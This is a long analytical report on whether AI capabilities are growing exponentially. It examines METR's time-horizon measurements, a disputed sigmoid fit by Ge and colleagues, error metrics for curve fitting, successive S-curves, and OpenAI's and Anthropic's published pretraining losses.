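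The choice of scale can change a forecast, but not the date when a model reaches a given level. In the hypothetical example, the model reaches a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks in year 4, whichever scale is used. But a straight line through years 3 and 4 predicts a time horizon of 28 hours in year 5 on a linear axis, and 64 hours on a logarithmic one. Anyone who extends a trend as a straight line should therefore have some reason to expect steady progress on the scale they chose.

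### Equal jumps in time horizon, unequal gains in ability

METR's standard method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve that could never turn downward, and it used the same curve for all the AIs.

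The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat stretch, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AIs. An AI therefore needs only a small gain in ability to move its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart.

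Nguyen and Fithian checked that the extra flexibility was not just fitting noise by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks and predicting the results on them from the rest. Both versions of their method did better than the best of METR's straight-line methods on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, typically from the GPT-4 era. The methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the correction changes the chart's earlier estimates more than its latest ones.

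The result also does not refute the exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian used no release dates in their fits and say explicitly that they do not challenge the trend. They also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates nearly matched the logarithms of METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption was apparently accurate enough over the whole set of tasks to give good estimates of ability, even where the corresponding estimates of human time were wrong. METR's chart may therefore show ability on these tasks more accurately than the hours it is labeled with, which fits Lewis's suspicion that the exponential comes from the units.

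The distinction will matter more as tasks get longer. The tasks in this analysis took people up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the conversion to stay nearly straight beyond that. If it became steep, time horizons would level off while ability kept rising at its old pace, and a forecaster could mistake this for the top of an S-curve. Another flat stretch would make time horizons rise sharply without any acceleration in ability. Their analysis predates the much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026.

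## The dispute over a sigmoid fit to METR's time horizons

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that the curve's inflection point had passed eight months earlier. METR had fitted an exponential to much the same data. The two sides disagreed largely because they measured a curve's error differently, and METR soon published new results that tested both forecasts.

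### METR's trend line

Once METR has estimated each model's time horizon, h, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against the model's release date, d:

ln h = β0 + β1 d

This describes exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / β1.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a programmer up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the rest took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven research-engineering problems had a fixed length of eight hours. To establish the lengths, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks, and the researchers estimated 21 lengths themselves. Each task's weight was one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family,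 so 16 closely related tasks counted as much as four unrelated ones.

The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trusted this doubling time more than any single model's estimate, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AIs raises the estimates for all models together. The 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days. The time horizon for o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, which was an early hint that growth was speeding up.

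In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines their old estimates with the new ones. Growth speeds up in both columns, but the difference between the columns comes mainly from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks,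 and METR estimated the length of the others. If those estimates are too high, recent growth looks faster than it was.

On its page of current measurements, METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The first is that growth has shown no sign of slowing, which makes the logistic "a poor fit". This is an overstatement, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit about as well as an exponential. The second reason, that early data barely constrain the ceiling, is better. But it is a reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, including a very high one, and doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

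### A midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 models that were at the frontier when they appeared, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve's ceiling, growth rate and midpoint to minimise its average squared difference from the estimates. The best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. They interpreted progress since o1-preview in September 2024 as the nearly straight middle of an S-curve. They presented their result as a direct challenge to METR's paper, which had reported that a sigmoid fit put the inflection point far in the future.

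The paper does not state the curve's ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's height at the midpoint in early June. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before the midpoint, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released a month after it. The curve therefore passes through roughly 100 minutes at the midpoint and levels off at around 200 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, was already most of the way to that ceiling.

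Ge and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. In their account, the ability of base models grew exponentially as developers added parameters and data, then flattened because further scaling cost too much. Training models to reason took over as the source of growth. They expressed this as a product:

h = c · b(d) · (1 + s · q(d))

Here b is base ability and q is reasoning ability, each following its own logistic curve, and c and s are constants. For a model without reasoning, the term with q disappears. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. The paper also proves that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential before it levels off.

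The paper therefore contains two incompatible forecasts for July 2026. The single sigmoid predicts that the time horizon will have almost reached its ceiling of about 200 minutes (3.3 hours). The two-part model predicts a time horizon close to the 6.4 hours or so that would result from doubling every 196 days from the level of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They call their comparison of errors unfair because the curves were fitted to different targets. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the assumption that base and reasoning ability multiply, and that dividing capability into these two leaves out much else that improved. They still consider continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim is to show how fragile such forecasts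 are. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, replaced the question in the title with the statement "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract also says the paper does not offer a rigorous forecast, and it adds a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts of AI progress.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues support the sigmoid with a table of mean squared errors. The values make sense only if they are in square minutes, so their square roots give a typical error in minutes.

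| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 | Time horizons |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 204 | 14 | Success on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | Logarithms of time horizons |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 | 23 | Success on tasks |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 | Success on tasks |

The table ranks the curves by their error in minutes, but only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error. METR's line minimises squared error in logarithms, and the two-part models maximise the likelihood of the AI models' successes and failures on METR's tasks. The two-part model with exponentials, in the last row, has an error over eight times as large as that of METR's line. However, it becomes an ordinary exponential when reasoning contributes nothing, so it could have done at least as well as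 METR's line if Ge and colleagues had fitted it to minimise errors in minutes. Its larger error is therefore little evidence of whether growth is exponential.

Whether errors are measured in minutes or logarithms also affects which models influence the fit most. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a time horizon of 200 seconds instead of 2. The error is only 3.3 minutes, or 11 when squared. If the curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10%, the error is 17 minutes, or about 300 when squared. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error therefore counts 27 times as much as the GPT-2 error when both are measured in minutes, but the GPT-2 error counts over 2,000 times as much when they are measured in logarithms.

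The sigmoid's shape, which is set by three parameters, therefore depends mostly on the five or six newest models. The curve is within about 5 minutes of METR's estimates on average, but the estimates themselves are far less precise. The 95% interval was 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some of the error in these estimates is common to all models and would not change the curve's shape, but such a close fit still means that the curve follows the noise as well as the trend.

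Logarithms suit these data better than raw minutes because the errors are proportional to the time horizon. In a list of common misreadings of the chart, one of the paper's lead researchers at METR wrote that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. Measured in minutes, that error is negligible for GPT-2 but enormous for GPT-5.

However, fitting logarithms can hide a recent slowdown. METR's data run from 2 seconds to 173 minutes, a span of more than 12 doublings. At its midpoint, a logistic curve is only one doubling below the exponential it initially followed. A line fitted to six years of logarithms could be off by one doubling in 12 and still have a very high R². Ge and colleagues are therefore right that METR's reported R² of 0.98 does not rule out a recent slowdown.

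A simpler check is to compare growth rates before and after the suspected slowdown. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine months later. The doubling time was about 175 days in the first period and 165 in the second. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate would have halved by the midpoint, so the doubling time should have become much longer. Each doubling time is based on only two uncertain estimates, but the comparison shows no sign of a slowdown.

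The same mismatch between minutes and logarithms has also produced evidence for the opposite conclusion. A hyperbola,

h = A/(t1 - t)^q

has shorter and shorter doubling times and becomes infinite at the date t1. With q = 1, it describes growth whose percentage rate is proportional to h. After GPT-5 appeared, a participant in an online forum fitted hyperbolas to METR's time horizons and reported much smaller errors than for an exponential. But the hyperbolas had been fitted to the time horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. When another participant fitted both to the time horizons, the exponential had about half the squared error of the hyperbola with q = 2. It also won clearly when both were fitted to logarithms, and the first participant accepted the correction.

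METR had made a similar comparison for models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A serious argument for eventual hyperbolic growth, which METR's researcher finds plausible, is that an AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and no exponential reaches infinity on a finite date. But this argument concerns the far end of the curve, and METR has little data on how such an acceleration would go.

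### The forecast and the next models

A result that contradicted the sigmoid was already public when the preprint appeared. On 19 December 2025, METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported as the highest to date. The estimate was well above the ceiling of about 3.3 hours that Ge and colleagues' curve implies. They did not include this model, although METR had tested it on the same tasks as the other 15 models.

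| Model | METR's estimate published | Task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 170 tasks | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 170 tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 228 tasks | 12 hours | 5 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 228 tasks | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 |

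*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the Pennsylvania fit first among its examples of premature sigmoids, relying on a chart by the commentator Tenobrus that compares the fitted curve with the next model to appear after the analysis. One new point would normally be weak evidence, especially from a test this noisy. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote of the Claude Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

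The comparison also has to account for the change of suite, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. If the ceiling rises by the same share, it becomes about 5.2 hours. That is just inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so this model's result alone did not quite rule out the curve. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, well above the adjusted ceiling. Together with the result for Claude Opus 4.5, these results make a plateau at the level the single sigmoid implied unlikely.

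These estimates are less informative about how fast the exponential is growing. GPT-5's estimated time horizon on the new tasks was 3.6 hours. Six months of growth would raise that to 6.8 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 9.3 hours with 131 days, or 14.7 hours with 89 days. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is between the last two, but its uncertainty interval includes all three.

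The 12 hours may also be too high. In March, after correcting a mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to 20%, METR (2026) tried other ways of calculating it, and most gave lower figures for recent models. The task lengths are also noisy. When several people attempt the same task, about 80% of their times are within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of its true length. The tasks that METR classifies as longest therefore likely include many whose length it has overestimated, which makes the models that solve them look better than they are. A rough correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7.6 hours.

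Another problem was that the estimate depended heavily on a few public tasks. When METR counted only its private tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 7.2, while most models' estimates changed by no more than 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, with success on one of them rising from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of work. With both adjustments, the estimate was 5.3 hours.

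These adjustments greatly change the apparent pace of growth. If GPT-5's figure is roughly right, the time horizon over the next six months doubled every 3.4 months by METR's main estimate, every 5.5 months after the noise correction, and every 10 months after both adjustments. A sceptic in March 2026 could therefore have argued that growth was slowing, but not that it had stopped near three hours. The next result, for Claude Mythos Preview, made a slowdown harder to argue, because the low end of its interval implies a doubling about every six months since GPT-5, although METR advises against extrapolating from measurements in this range.

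The two-part model held up longer because it did not predict a plateau until after July 2026, but it underestimated the level. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours on the new tasks, while the model and METR's old trend both predicted roughly 6 hours for July. The change of task suite accounts for part of the difference, but METR's seven-month exponential was also too low, so a faster exponential fits the results better than either forecast.

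Some critics, such as Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, reject the measure itself. Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too contrived, and the people it timed too few and too unrepresentative, for the chart to show much about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. If so, the sigmoid fit is undermined as much as the exponential, since both use METR's estimates. Kwa and colleagues found that models perform worse on their messier tasks, which give less feedback or require an agent to look for information. But progress on those tasks followed a similar trend, with no sign of a separate plateau.

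### A test that runs out of hard tasks

METR's 228-task suite could not have reliably shown a plateau after May 2026, because it had too few hard tasks. Locating a model's time horizon requires enough tasks that the model still fails. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

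Five tasks provide little evidence about which of two models has the longer time horizon. Two hypothetical models have true time horizons of 40 and 100 hours, and success falls with task length as slowly for both as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. By METR's formula, the first should solve about 63% of 16-hour tasks and 54% of 30-hour tasks, and the second about 75% and 67%. Across five tasks of these lengths, the second model would on average solve less than one task more than the first, so chance could easily reverse their order.

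With so few long tasks, the estimate also depends on how the model does on easy ones. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Strictly better results lowered the estimate because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope down more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. If future models stopped making careless mistakes on short tasks, their measured time horizons could fall even as the models improved.

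A flat line on this suite could therefore mean that models had stopped improving or that the test could no longer measure their improvement. A further rise would be equally hard to interpret. METR said in May that the tasks could still distinguish a much stronger model from the public state of the art, but it stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours. Its page at the time listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

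Newsroom America reports exponential growth for some capabilities in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. This is evidence against the plateau that the two-part model predicted for the second half of the year. It is weaker evidence than an unbroken series would have been, because the update added much longer tasks, and the January revision had already shown that new tasks alone can shorten the doubling time. A bend or jump where one suite replaces another may come from the tasks. Detecting a real slowdown would require testing models from before and after the suspected turn on the same suite, with enough tasks that are too hard for even the strongest models.

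## Successive S-curves and the pause in pretraining from 2023 to 2025

A technology can keep improving after the gains from its first method level off, if engineers find another method to replace it. A long exponential trend may therefore consist of many S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens. Ge and colleagues applied this idea to AI in their two-part model of base ability and reasoning. If they are right, the trend will last only as long as engineers keep finding new methods.

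### Airspeed records from propellers to jets

Official airspeed records, which cover only aircraft that take off under their own power, show how one type of engine took over from another.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record in km/h | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin | Piston | 204 | |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 709 | 6.1% |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 | 1.3% |
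| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 | 4.4% |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 | 5.8% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,331 | 6.9% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A | Jet | 3,530 | 0.5% |

From 1913 to 1965 the airspeed record grew by an average of 5.5% a year, doubling about every 13 years. Progress with any one type of engine was less steady. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, and the record rose by only 6% between 1934 and 1939. No piston-engined aircraft beat the 1939 speed for 30 years, and the one that did was only 3% faster.

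By then the next curve had already begun. The first jet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, flew four months after the 1939 record. It was slower than the record holder, so someone looking only at a chart of records would not have seen it and could reasonably have concluded that aircraft were near their top speed. Six years later the record was 29% higher.

The SR-71A's 1976 speed record still stands. If growth of 5.5% a year had continued, the record would now be over 50,000 km/h, fast enough to escape Earth's gravity. Faster flight was possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it did not qualify for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. The record probably stopped rising mainly because satellites and missiles could do much of the work that had justified very fast aircraft.

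### Adding and multiplying S-curves

Suppose new methods arrive at regular intervals and each adds the same amount to performance along a logistic curve. If the midpoints of successive curves are 2.9 early doubling times apart, total performance rises in an almost perfectly straight line, with a slope that varies by only 0.2%. At 5.8 doubling times apart, the slope varies by 14% around its average, which noisy data would easily hide. At 8.7, the slope ranges from 54% to 153% of its average, and the total looks like a staircase.

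The trend becomes exponential if each method multiplies performance. For example, if every method raises performance tenfold, the logarithm of performance rises in equal steps, and closely spaced steps approximate a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Methods that add to performance also produce an exponential trend if each method's ceiling is a fixed multiple of the previous one.

When a trend is made up of successive S-curves, it is hard to predict when it will end. Early in the last method's rise, total progress looks the same as it did at that stage of every earlier method. The slowdown becomes visible only when no new method takes over as the last one levels off.

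### The theorem on products of sigmoids

Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a different kind of product, in which each factor is a logistic curve that starts near zero:

f(x) = σ(x - α) · σ(x - 2α) · ... · σ(x - kα)

Here x is time and k is the number of components of AI capability, such as base ability and reasoning. Each component has a ceiling of 1, and their inflection points come at α, 2α, ..., kα. The theorem requires α to be at least 2.

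Well before its inflection point at iα, a component is close to the exponential e^(x - iα). Well after that point, it is close to 1 and hardly affects the product. Before the first inflection point, all k components are therefore growing and f is proportional to e^(kx). Once j components have levelled off, only the other k - j still contribute. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, which here form an arithmetic series, so between the first and last inflection points f is roughly

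exp(-(α/2)(k - x/α)^2)

After the last inflection point, f is between 1/4 and 1, so it can grow at most fourfold. The following example has four components with inflection points 4 units of time apart.

| Stage | Growth rate | Growth over the next 4 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units before the first inflection point | 4.0 | 4.4 million times |
| First inflection point | 3.5 | 160,000 times |
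| Second inflection point | 2.5 | 3,000 times |
| Third inflection point | 1.5 | 56 times |
| Fourth and last inflection point | 0.5 | 2 times |

Ge and colleagues summarise the result as exponential progress until the final inflection point, with a base that shrinks over time. Only the first phase is strictly exponential. By the last inflection point in this example, the doubling time is nearly eight times as long as at the start. METR's doubling times shortened over the years, so the theorem's curve does not match the record it is supposed to explain.

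The mismatch comes from the theorem's odd assumption that every component contributes to growth from the beginning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Under this assumption, training models to reason would have been speeding up progress in 2019, years before OpenAI released o1. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data avoids this problem because its reasoning factor equals 1 for models without reasoning. A series of such factors can sustain steady exponential growth until the last one has nearly leveled off.

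Both versions fix the number of components in advance, so growth has to end. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop, and write that only experts in the field can judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The theorem describes what happens after the last new method, but provides no evidence about whether k is 2 or 20.

Even a single method can prolong a trend if companies adopt it at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread, notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. It suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning.

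### Reports of a wall in late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a Transformer article from later that year, the model's cool reception seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before.

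One explanation was that pretraining had reached a real limit. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but there was only one internet to train on. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, later seemed to support this view. According to Transformer, xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed xAI's algorithms instead.

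A shortage of chips was another possible cause. Continuing the old trend would have required about 10^27 arithmetic operations to pretrain GPT-5. By You's estimates, OpenAI had about 500,000 specialised chips (GPUs) at the start of 2025, and such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably more. A comparison with GPT-4, which was reportedly trained on 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, gave a much higher figure. A run 100 times as large would have needed about 800,000 newer chips for as long, more than OpenAI owned. Even using 200,000 would have left far fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers.

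For a time, developers could also train existing models to reason, which produced gains comparable to those from a larger pretraining run at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining was only paused until gains from reasoning became equally expensive. Epoch AI's researchers thought that the growth in spending on reasoning training could not last much more than a year.

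These explanations are compatible, but they imply different futures. If pretraining had reached a hard limit, new base models would continue to disappoint. If chips were scarce, progress would resume as data centres opened. You's forecast was that no training run would reach 10^27 operations before 2027. If reasoning was a better investment, pretraining would resume once its returns were competitive again. At the time, outsiders could not test these predictions directly, because the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret.

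### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Two weeks later, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and also compared the OpenAI models' losses with their scores on an internal version of the ECI. The first two values below come from Pachocki's text, and the others from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

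| Base or released model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, as a geometric mean over all tokens. The figure is 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

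Loss barely changed in the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3. Zvi, reading values from the chart, finds little difference as late as GPT-5.2 and dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, summarise the 13 published models with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on the fit.

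The earlier rate is an average over a fast period and a pause. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year or less, then by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3. The pace since February 2026 is probably no more than about twice as fast as the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The sevenfold figure therefore partly reflects how little OpenAI's main models improved at pretraining in between. Widely spaced S-curves would also produce fast progress, a pause and then fast progress again.

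GPT-4o and o3 show how much a model can improve without better pretraining. Their losses differ by 0.002, but their capability scores differ by 22 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public ECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The comparison does not depend on Anthropic's version of the index, because Epoch AI gives similar scores of about 143 for o1 and 147 for o3.

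GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run had helped. According to Zvi's reading of the chart, GPT-4.5's loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI could evidently build a better base model by early 2025, but it got better results from reinforcement learning on a weaker one.

Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own data, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Losses this close suggest that both companies may have been further training the same or very similar base models. If so, the flat part of each chart does not show repeated failures to improve pretraining.

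### Doubts about the measurements

Zvi notes that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out set of internal code is small. A small set makes each loss value noisier, although this matters less when all the models are tested on the same text. The choice of code could matter more, because a developer that put more code into its training data might see this loss drop sharply even if the model improved little at anything else. Pachocki says OpenAI chose the codebase because it relies on those figures most, and warns that code is a poor guide to the general ability of models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

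The pause may also look flatter than it was because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so some tokens cover more text and are harder to predict. Zvi reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, and the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale, a clear improvement on GPT-4. The tokenizer change could not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

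According to Zvi, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on the same data with the same tokenizer, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. So another company's model can reach a loss below 0.9 on OpenAI's code, but one model's result is not enough to confirm the timing of the acceleration.

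Anthropic's series is a better check because it uses different data. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then to 0.250 in April 2026, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. The renewed progress is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of OpenAI's codebase alone, but the size of the acceleration might be.

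The floor, or irreducible loss, is unknown, so it is hard to say how much of the possible improvement OpenAI has already made. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is about 0.15 lower than GPT-4's. That drop is 71% of GPT-4's reducible loss if the floor is 0.7, but 36% if it is 0.5. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, so he evidently thinks the floor is lower than that. An approaching floor would slow progress on loss, so it cannot explain the acceleration in 2026.

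Estimates of the loss floor made during the pause could have been badly wrong. Suppose GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4 only in having ten times the compute. The original Chinchilla exponents imply that this removes 30% of reducible loss, so a drop from 0.91 to 0.876 would put the floor at about 0.80. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is already below that.

Even an accurate loss is an imperfect guide to performance. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also rewards confidence. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 55%, so its first choice is always right. Another model gives the correct token 95% on four tokens out of five, but only 20% on the fifth, where its first choice is wrong. The second model has the lower average loss, 0.36 against 0.60, even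 though its first choice is right only 80% of the time.

### How the pause ended

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's losses as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and had only become less exciting than reasoning. That is fair for 2022 to 2026 as a whole, and GPT-4.5 shows that improvement was possible midway through. But OpenAI's main models barely improved on this measure for more than two years, so it was accurate to call that a plateau in 2025. It was wrong to assume that the plateau was permanent, or that capability as a whole had stopped improving.

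The 2026 losses rule out a hard limit at the level of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, but the methods of 2024 may still have been approaching a limit of their own. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and less to AI automating the work. Readers can't tell from the chart how much came from research and how much from compute, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

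Anthropic's figures suggest that better methods can matter more than larger training runs. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most Claude models from 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far less. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed on the old GPT trend. According to 机器之心, these models include some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A chip shortage could therefore have delayed progress by limiting research, even if no single model needed a very large training run.

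Ge and colleagues expected base ability to level off after late 2024, which fits the losses of OpenAI's models for about the next year but not the sharp improvement in 2026. This is not a direct test, because loss and their estimate of base ability are different quantities. Still, their model gives each component only one S-curve, while pretraining seems to have begun a second. A forecast that includes only today's methods and assumes each will level off permanently may miss growth from old methods as well as new ones.

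Sceptics can reply that one recovery does not guarantee another. The airspeed record rose faster again after the slow years before 1939, but it stopped rising in 1976. The pause in pretraining also slowed progress relatively little because reinforcement learning had just become effective. If pretraining and reinforcement learning slowed at once and no other method was ready, capability could level off even though each had recovered from earlier pauses.

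In 2026, loss began falling several times faster, but for unexplained reasons neither the ECI nor METR's capability index accelerated at the same time. In a research note that METR describes as less reviewed than its reports, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to solve problems. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, as they apparently did from GPT-4o to o3. If such improvements slowed just as pretraining sped up, the two changes could have roughly cancelled out, leaving the indices on their earlier trend.

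## Whether broad capability indices show a slowdown

Scores on a single test flatten once models approach full marks, so a slowdown in AI as a whole should be easier to see in an index that combines many tests. The ECI drew on 37 benchmarks in spring 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The index shows no lasting slowdown up to November 2026. Since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the best score has risen about twice as fast as before.

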